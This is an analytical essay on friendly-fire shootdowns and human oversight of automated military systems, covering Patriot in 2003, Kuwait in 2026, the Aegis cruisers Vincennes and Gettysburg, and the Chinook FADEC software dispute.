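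Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, emphasised problems outside the company. Its spokesman quoted the Defense Science Board to MIT Technology Review on two shortfalls that went beyond Patriot, in identifying aircraft and in knowing what else was in the sky. The Board had also named a third shortfall, in Patriot's own operating philosophy, displays and software.

Experts disagree about whether the automatic mode fired at White. In Hawley's account, nobody ordered the shot, and the computer fired as soon as a launcher was ready. But Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, wrote in 2019 that an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", a finding quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Both men knew the evidence well.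 Hawley worked on the Army's human-factors review, and Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance. Hawley's version is more detailed and fits better with press accounts of the order to ready the launchers. If Lewis is right, however, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved either aircraft, because a person approved the shot in both cases.

### The remedies and their costs

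In the 2003 briefing that Government Executive described, the Army's Center for Lessons Learned advised crews to operate Patriot manually. It separately urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units", an air-defence term for units operating without their headquarters, whatever mode their computers are in. The battery that shot down the Tornado was nearly autonomous in this sense, with only a relayed radio link to its battalion.

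The centre had little faith in electronic identification either. In earlier tests, so many radars had challenged the same aircraft that their transponders jammed. The centre preferred procedures, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. Safe areas work without a transponder, but only if planners draw them sensibly and pilots keep to them. The Tornado had reportedly missed the zone set aside for its return, and the RAF board faulted the planners for ignoring the reach of the Patriot batteries.

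Manual operation costs little against aircraft, but ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each step.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, imposed the harshest remedy after White's death. It barred them from firing at anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Had this rule been in place earlier, it would probably have prevented both shootdowns, since radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft that the batteries could not identify. But a ballistic missile can land before permission arrives, and Hawley thinks the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction caused no coalition losses because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

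The Defense Science Board wanted several layers of protection. It recommended repairing Mode 4, the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also wanted safe return corridors, and it wanted Patriot to share tracks with the Navy's Aegis ships and with AWACS, the Air Force's radar planes. The communication links and the ability to match one radar's track with another's were both missing, although officials tended to assume that this sharing already happened.

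Layered checks are attractive because all of them together can fail far less often than any one alone. The Board thought the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Taking two million as a rough figure, two shootdowns would be one failure per million, which is far better than a single transponder check is likely to achieve. Three checks that each fail once in a hundred times would achieve that rate, because 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in a million, but only if they fail independently. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its communications equipment, and this one deficiency left its crew without both the wider air picture and easy access to a second opinion.

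The Board's other main recommendation was more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Board predicted that in future wars Patriot would face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would then have more decisions to make and less time for each. The Board kept its full report classified and did not explain in the public summary how operators would manage.

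The Army did make one useful change to the equipment. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Under Weapon Safe, the operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so bringing a launcher to ready no longer also gives it permission to fire. However, Weapon Safe cannot ensure that the operator's consent is well informed.

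### Hawley's argument

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence artillery, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who had been warning against the automatic mode since 1992. Hawley gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist from the inquiry later told Hawley the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

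Hawley's team faulted both Patriot's design and its use. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, which Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Crews then relied on the system more than its performance justified, which he calls automation misuse.

Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. If the computer wrongly labels N friendly aircraft as hostile and the crew approve a fraction a of those labels, they will fire at aN friendly aircraft. Training a crew to trust the system pushes a towards 1, so the approval step prevents almost none of these shots. A crew can lower a by refusing more shots of every kind, but they will also let more real missiles through. Hawley wants crews with enough expertise to refuse shots at friendly aircraft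 while still firing at real missiles.

He is scathing about the official safeguard, "positive human control" over systems such as Patriot. American rules had required it for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience, developers and commanders were satisfied with "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode because he thinks it is clearly necessary against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. He sets three conditions for using such systems prudently.

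**Users must accept that the system is fallible.** They should build trust gradually, from experience, and learn when it is justified. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change since 2003 may be its acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But crews get little experience of real engagements. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries for the 2003 invasion, and they made only 11 engagements, so most never fired. Crews have to learn from simulations instead, and a simulation can include only the faults that somebody thought to program.

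**Crews must be expert.** Hawley wants training built on difficult cases and deliberate practice (repeated work on specific weaknesses with feedback from an expert). His team tried this with soldiers from an operational unit, using stand-alone trainers, new lessons and experienced instructors. He reports positive results, but he was assessing his own programme and gives no scores. The Army let units acquire the training equipment but did little to change the teaching. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses without making the courses much longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. The Army could meet this condition if it changed its budgets and personnel rules, but Hawley spent five years pressing for reform with limited success.

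**Developers must test the system with its users while they can still change it.** The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to reconsider it. Patriot entered service in 1984, so this condition can now apply only to its upgrades. During tests of those upgrades, Hawley still saw incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the test script.

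Meeting all three conditions would still not make supervision reliable. Expertise helps a person judge a suspicious track, but it does not keep them alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes in which nothing happens. Hawley concedes this, calling mistakes like those of 2003 "normal accidents" (Perrow's term) and expecting them to remain possible for the foreseeable future. His conditions are therefore best understood as a minimum. The automatic mode should stay off unless they are met, and even then it is worth using only where the threat is grave enough to justify some mistaken shots. Hawley is thus closer to those who would switch the system off than his long campaign for better training might suggest.

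His exception for mass attacks is also hard to apply, because somebody has to recognise that a mass attack is under way. Patriot screens in 2003 sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, according to the reporter Robert Riggs, quoted in The Register. A crew told to switch to automatic whenever many missiles appeared might do so in response to false tracks. The decision needs evidence from outside the battery, preferably from a different kind of sensor that has detected the launches.

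### What doctrine permits now

By about 2020 the Army had settled on a rule that depends on the type of target. Under the Army's air and missile defence manual, quoted by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". In this mode the computer still detects and tracks the target, but a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose manual or automatic mode, and crews typically use automatic.

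This restriction would not have applied to either shootdown in 2003, because the computer had labelled both aircraft as types of missile that crews still usually engage automatically.

Commanders can also restrict firing. According to the U.S. Army's field manual FM 3-01 (2020), they generally order "weapons hold", the strictest of three levels of control over firing, when the threat is low or many friendly aircraft are nearby. Many were flying over Iraq in 2003. But the Army adds that the right of self-defence is never denied, and the crew gave self-defence as their reason for shooting at the Tornado. That passage concerns ground brigades defending themselves, so the orders for a Patriot battery may be tighter. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot, which is hard to reconcile with automatic fire unless the Air Force gives permission in advance.

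The case for automatic fire is strong against ballistic missiles and much weaker against anti-radiation missiles. Lewis recommends "tactical patience", which means accepting more risk to a machine to gain time to identify the target. He mainly has uncrewed systems in mind, and a Patriot battery has a crew, but when an American F-16 hit a Patriot battery with an anti-radiation missile in March 2003, it wrecked the radar and injured nobody. One lucky escape proves little, and a battery without a radar can't protect others from ballistic missiles. But the RAF board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and the Army has not publicly explained why speed should usually take priority against anti-radiation missiles.

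### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

On the third morning of the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military's regional command, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. "Air defences" can include both missile batteries and fighters, and CENTCOM did not specify which it meant.

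The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that rumours first blamed a ground-based system. Patriot was an obvious candidate, since Kuwait operates it and it had shot down friendly aircraft before. By 3 March the Wall Street Journal had reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Two days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) acknowledged the Journal's report but still said the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. It gave no source for this consensus and used the incident to warn about automated weapons.

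The evidence that an F/A-18 was responsible is better, though far from conclusive. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that the Journal relied on three people familiar with initial reports. Unnamed sources also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably to blame (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*), but the two outlets may have spoken to the same people. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the Journal's sources described a single jet launching three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

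The damage to one F-15E also seemed consistent with an air-to-air missile, according to The War Zone. Its later article, *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, added that the crews might have had no warning if the missiles were heat-seeking, because such missiles home in passively.

In June, three men who claimed to be Iranian pilots said on Iranian state television that their F-5 raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Iranian aircraft were attacking around that time, so this is possible. But the men had an obvious reason to claim credit, and they dated their raid to the second day of the war, whereas the F-15Es came down on the third, Kuwaiti time.

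Official accounts have added little since March. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but does not identify the weapon. Kuwait's responsibility is well established because it has acknowledged the incident. One of its F/A-18s probably fired the missiles, but this is unconfirmed.

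If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down the F-15Es, turning off automatic fire on every Patriot in the country would not have prevented it. Blaming the pilot would also be hasty, because investigators have not published what he could see on his displays, what his controllers told him, or whether the American jets answered an IFF challenge.

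## Two Aegis cruisers: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

The US Navy cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg both carried Aegis, and each shot down an aircraft after its captain decided to fire. The Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while its computer was tracking the aircraft correctly, whereas the computer had labelled both jets as missiles when Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in 2024 while the ship's identification equipment was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know about the fault.

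Aegis joins a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles into one system. It can monitor hundreds of targets at once, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. The computers combine the radar tracks with IFF replies, share them with other ships and display them to the crew. The crew still had to identify each track and decide whether to fire. Admiral William Crowe, America's most senior military officer in 1988, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. They labelled the tracks themselves, and everyone then saw those labels on the screens.

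### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with about 290 people aboard. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and from testimony. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments by the officers above him.

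| Iranian time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10.19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew broadcast the first warning |
| 10.20 | 34 | 6,160 | An IFF reading suggests an F-14, and the crew relabel the track |
| 10.21 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
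| 10.22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10.23 | 16 | 11,230 | The captain soon begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 10.24 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship fires two missiles |
| 10.24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he gave most of his attention to the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the control room. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself.

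The airliner answered none of the ship's warnings. Fogarty thought that its pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. According to a contributor to RISKS Digest (1988), Iran's air force chief told a news conference that Iranian pilots usually ignored calls from American ships because there were so many. On the civil frequency, the Vincennes gave a course and speed but no transponder code, so a pilot had to work out whether the ship meant him. The last warning, from the frigate Sides, included the code, and Fogarty recommended that every ship include it in future.

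### A climb reported as a descent

According to the tapes, the airliner climbed until the missiles hit it. Both the radar and the aircraft's transponder showed this. The Navy, whose laboratory analysed the tapes, had an interest in defending Aegis, but sailors on the Sides, 18 miles away, also remembered the aircraft climbing.

The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor at one of the ship's air-defence consoles. He reported that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile and gaining speed. Its speed had risen for most of the flight, as an airliner's does after take-off. He repeated his warnings whenever there was a gap on the crowded internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the captain's air-warfare adviser as Commander Lustig. Lustig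 passed the reports on to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him, where the correct altitude was available.

Navy doctors suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data. They called this "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit. The doctors reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed, and such a diagnosis seems hard to test afterwards. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

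The figures fit a mix-up between range and altitude well. If someone reads range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet, an aircraft appears to be at 11,000 feet when it is eleven miles away and at 10,000 feet when it is ten miles away. It seems to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate the coordinator reported. He later remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet and ten miles, when the tapes recorded it at 12,950 feet. This does not prove that there was a mix-up, and stress would have made one more likely, but a better display might have prevented it.

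Several sailors also remembered seeing 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch. Fogarty found this figure on the tapes 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. Those sailors had probably read their displays correctly but later misremembered the time. The ship's account after the shooting contained the same error. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

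The way Rogers had organised the watch made a check less likely. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced officer in the post that normally ran the ship's air defence. Crist thought this had removed a second check on reports from the consoles. The coordinator considered the replacement weak and began to lead the team himself. The officer beside Rogers also had to relay reports by radio, which left him less time to assess the track.

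### An F-14 that was probably on the ground

The airliner transmitted a civil IFF code, Mode III 6760, throughout its flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor's IFF unit briefly showed a military code, Mode II 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iran's F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could transmit in Mode II.

The reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The IFF unit could pick up replies from only one area at a time, called the range gate, and an operator had to move the gate by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the airport, and nobody moved the gate from there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from the airfield could have reached the ship. At Dhahran in 1991, the Patriot's range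 gate was also in the wrong place, but its computer had put it there.

Aegis's automatic IFF challenges received only the civil code, as did a further challenge by the coordinator. By then an operator had labelled the track an F-14 on the large screens, and the label stayed. Rogers told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching, and the commander agreed that Rogers could fire if warnings failed. The commander had no live data of his own, so his approval added no new evidence.

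Recent experience may have made the label more believable. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. Crews who judged by the aircraft they had challenged would have badly overestimated the chance that the next aircraft was military.

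One officer on the Vincennes did notice the aircraft climbing. He jumped up and told Rogers that it was "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, two crew members recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight to Dubai. The captain of the Sides also judged that it was no threat, partly because it would pass clear of his ship and because even an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. He wasn't in a gunfight or in the aircraft's path, so his judgement is an imperfect standard for Rogers, but the information needed to doubt the label was available.

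### The argument over blame

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. He found no negligence by any American, held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle, and recommended no discipline. He called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent had mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal, and gave him a letter of censure for failing to check it. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered. A correct IFF reading would not have proved it harmless, because a hostile aircraft could use a civil code. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's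 advice.

Crowe's argument makes the crew's mistakes less important but the policy harder to defend. If Rogers would have fired even with the correct altitude and code in front of him, an airliner on a normal flight had almost no way of showing that it was safe. The fault would then lie in the rules of engagement, or in putting the ship there. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules, but he proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, which would have shifted the burden of avoiding another accident onto the airlines.

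Engineers had begun arguing about the shootdown within days, before any of these findings appeared. Much of the argument took place in RISKS Digest, an electronic forum on the dangers of computers, moderated by Peter Neumann. On 11 July 1988 he circulated a Washington Post story in which unnamed military officials blamed the computers for deducing that the airliner was hostile. The newspaper suggested that the dead might be the first known victims of artificial intelligence. The tapes later undermined this account by showing that crew members had chosen the F-14 label and that the computer held the correct civil code.

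David Parnas, a computer scientist, had already been more careful in the 8 July 1988 issue of RISKS Digest. He wrote that nobody should expect a system designed mainly against low, fast missiles to tell one kind of aircraft from another. He thought a crew who assumed it could had made an error, but he warned that too little was known to judge. Crowe's description of Aegis a month later supported him. Another contributor, Henry Spencer, defended the crew by arguing that anyone who wants to survive in a war zone will tend to shoot first. He added that passengers who treated the flight as a normal one were misinformed or crazy. That is harsh on people whose pilot probably did not know about the battle, since the control tower had failed to warn him.

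Critics also attacked Aegis's test record. Congressman Denny Smith said on television that its type of radar had proved "flawed almost every time" in recent Navy tests. But the tapes show that the radar followed the airliner accurately, which weakens this explanation for the shootdown. Other critics, quoted by Time, thought Aegis better suited to the open ocean than to the crowded Gulf. Fogarty partly agreed, writing that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had been designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Time also reported suspicions that officials had leaked the findings of human error to protect Aegis, on which 14 carrier groups relied. Officials had a motive to do so, but the witnesses on the Sides make it unlikely that the Navy invented the climb.

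Some participants thought the technical argument addressed the wrong question. Herb Lin, who moderated a forum on arms policy, wrote in RISKS Digest that "The technology doesn't matter; the policy does." He argued that the military had known for 20 years that identification was a very hard problem, and that the next mistake would have a different cause. If the United States was determined to protect innocent people, he said, it should keep its ships out of the Gulf. Gary Chapman, who ran the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, thought engineers should question the political setting in which others would use their systems.

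Tom Holroyd made a narrower version of this argument in *does AI kill?* (1988), on another mailing list, AIList Digest. He blamed Rogers and his superiors for using the system among commercial flights, and asked "whether it should be switched on in a situation like that". Switching off Aegis while keeping the ship in the strait would have been a poor remedy, because Aegis provided the best evidence that the airliner was climbing. Keeping the ship away would have prevented the accident, but Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the best defence against Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch.

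John Ockerbloom, writing to the same list, said that experienced people should trust their own judgement over a program's when they have no time to find out how it reached its answer. That may be good advice about a computer's recommendation, but the Vincennes crew needed to check a measurement. Rogers's adviser told the inquiry that the data had meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable, but these experts were wrong.

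In May 1989 Steve Philipson, who had read the declassified report, corrected a summary of Matt Jaffe's remarks on the design of Aegis. The summary suggested that an old Mode II code might have stayed on the display after the reply stopped. Philipson answered in RISKS Digest (1989) that the crew's displays had clearly shown the later civil replies, each with the current altitude. He also noticed that Rogers had seemed to hear of the descent from several people, but that nearly all the reports traced back to one man. Fogarty was less sure about this. Three others had supported the coordinator, and Crowe wrote that it was unclear whether they had reached the same view independently. Philipson wanted clearer displays and clearer roles in the control room.

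### Whether Aegis worked

Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, and he was right if the system does not include the people reading its screens. But he also listed among its main advantages displays that convey information better to its users, and by that standard it did much less well. The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers showed tracks on a map but could not show altitude in real time. To find it, someone had to select the track and read the figure on a smaller console display. Nothing showed directly whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive readings in his head.

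The screens also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Rogers found the aircraft more suspicious because it was off the centreline, although it was off by little more than three miles.

The Los Angeles Times editorial on the inquiry, *Tragedy Without Blame*, argued that if even well-trained crews distort data under stress, the system needs a lot of remedial work before anyone can call it effective. This is a better standard than Crowe's, because the Navy bought Aegis for combat, which is stressful. The standard does not make the display the main cause, since Lustig could have found the right altitude with a glance but did not look. But the word "ascending" on the large screens would have shown the contradiction to everyone at once, including the officer who already suspected an airliner.

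The Pentagon accepted much of this while clearing everyone involved. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF range gate that follows the selected track. He also wanted some target drones in exercises to fly like airliners and transmit civil codes. Crowe asked for a way to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

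### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at Navy ships there for more than a year. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, F/A-18s were returning to the carrier after the group's first strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew mistook one for a Houthi cruise missile and fired at it and then at a second jet, all within about a minute.

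The first jet's two crew members saw the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and it destroyed their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which drew on the investigation the Navy published in December 2025.

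This time the equipment was giving the crew poor information. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that the ship's IFF had often failed intermittently, showing old replies, missing some and failing to match others to the shared radar picture. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had worked badly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. To let a helicopter land, the ship had also restricted its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

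The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so they could easily read too much into a missing reply. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a working system gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and none from missiles. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faults make the system miss half of those replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. A crew that has not been told about the fault can therefore reason sensibly from a missing reply and still be badly misled.

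The crew also mistakenly believed that all the friendly jets had already landed. Commanders had reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence that night, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he raised concerns with his superiors. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence plan, but not every unit received it. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, even though it was responsible for the group's air defence.

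The ship had also had little practice with the group. It had spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier. One official complained that a joint exercise had lasted only two days, so the crews had worked through a list of tasks without a chance to repeat the ones that went badly.

After the first launch, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet. But the third jet was still at risk, and nothing in the published account suggests that the command chain saved it.

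### The finding against the captain

Investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Their main finding called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), The Washington Times (2025) and Task & Purpose. Only TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The first wording is very probably right, since four outlets are unlikely to have made the same copying error.

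A more important difference concerns the equipment. The Navy's summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist goes further and reports that no mechanical failures contributed. This is hard to reconcile with passages quoted by TWZ, in which investigators list the IFF and Link 16 faults among the circumstances of the decision.

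A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has begun 15 training initiatives. Hodges could not have rewritten the software, but investigators argued that he could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and his crew's weak proficiency. That criticism is fair if he knew how often the IFF failed, as several of his sailors did. The investigators also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. Because other ships had the same fault, replacing one captain would have done little to prevent a repeat.

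The Vincennes's crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted Aegis's data more, whereas trusting the IFF less might have kept the Gettysburg's crew from shooting down the jet. Checking the information against a separate source would have helped in both cases. Lustig had the altitude on his console, and the Gettysburg could have asked the carrier whether any of its jets were still in the air. On both ships, doubts did not change the decision. Rogers heard "possible COMAIR" and carried on, and investigators found that nobody on the Gettysburg challenged the captain forcefully enough.

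The Navy also judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The Gettysburg's investigators judged Hodges's decision against the "totality of information available", which included evidence his team had failed to report to him. Rogers would probably have fared badly by that standard, because the correct altitude and civil code were available a few feet away. Hodges would have had a much better defence under Fogarty's. The later standard gives captains more reason to find out what their equipment and crews are getting wrong, but it can also hold a captain responsible for faults that nobody reported to him.

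Rogers faced no disciplinary action over the deaths of 290 people, and President Reagan agreed with the Pentagon's handling of the inquiry, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The victims' families went to court, and the United States later reached a settlement with Iran. Nobody died in the Gettysburg shootdown. It is less clear what happened to Hodges. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy fired him for cause. A third party posted on social media what the shot-down pilot had told squadron mates, and investigators linked such disclosures to the aircrew's distress at an apparent lack of accountability. The Navy says it took action against those involved, but a senior officer told reporters he felt no obligation to publish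 the results.

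## The Chinook crash of 1994: pilots blamed, software in doubt

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter, serial number ZD576, flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. Two air marshals found the pilots grossly negligent. The government set that finding aside in 2011, but no inquiry has established why the aircraft crashed. Unlike the Patriot and Aegis crews, who had to decide whether to act on what a computer showed them, the Chinook's pilots had to rely on software, because it controlled the fuel to both engines throughout the flight. Officials decided to trust that software when they released the aircraft to the squadrons without the support of their own test centre.

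### Software between the pilot and the engines

In the early 1990s the RAF sent its Chinooks back to Boeing for an upgrade from the HC-1 standard to the HC-2, or Mark 2. The new version had a Full Authority Digital Engine Control (FADEC), which puts software between the pilot and direct control of the fuel flow (The Register, 2010). A helicopter's rotors have to turn at a nearly constant speed, so the engines need more fuel whenever the pilot asks for more lift, and FADEC adjusts the flow automatically. If it supplies too little, the rotors slow and the aircraft sinks, and if it supplies too much, an engine can run fast enough to damage itself. Each engine's controller had a main channel, the primary lane, and a backup, the reversionary lane.

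According to *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), the independent inquiry led by the retired judge Lord Philip, FADEC was meant to improve performance and reliability and make the aircraft easier to fly. But its development had gone badly. Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989* reports that the contractors identified a problem with the software's fault logic after an accident at Boeing's test facility in Delaware in January 1989. In evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, Computer Weekly said the RAF brought FADEC into service while the Ministry of Defence was taking legal action against the system's suppliers, claiming that they had not designed the software to international avionics standards.

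In 1993 a contractor, EDS-Scicon, examined the code but abandoned the assessment after finding hundreds of anomalies, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash*. An anomaly is anything in the code that a reviewer cannot reconcile with the specification or with good practice, and many are harmless. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* reports that EDS feared there were so many anomalies that the ministry would overlook the importance of each one.

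EDS was particularly worried about an anomaly in the backup lane, where the code used the address of a single byte but the processor expected the address of a two-byte word. Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, gave an assurance that it behaved correctly. EDS was not satisfied, because the code relied on an undocumented feature of the Intel chip, and a manufacturing change might remove that feature even if the program stayed the same.

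An internal memo quoted in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) called this reliance "positively dangerous". Later sources use the phrase more broadly. BBC's *Mull of Kintyre Chinook report ends 17-year dispute* applies it to the engine software as a whole, and the relatives' petition, in Chinook Justice Campaign's *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (2026), applies it to the aircraft. The memo's narrower criticism is still serious, since a backup has to work when the main channel has already failed, but it does not cover the whole helicopter. There is better support than this phrase for the broader criticism of the software. Its deficiencies meant that the pilot's full control of the engines "could not be assured", according to a BBC report relayed by the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Chinook Helicopter Crash*.

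### The testers and the release

The Aircraft and Armament Experimental Establishment at Boscombe Down tested military aircraft and advised the ministry on whether to accept them. In 1993 its staff told the Chinook project team that they could not support the HC-2's release because they had been unable to verify the FADEC software or adequately quantify its unpredictable performance. They wanted the software rewritten. Computer Weekly told the committee that the RAF and the ministry declined because a rewrite would have disrupted the upgrade and because senior RAF officers considered the concerns exaggerated. The number of available Chinooks was also at a record low.

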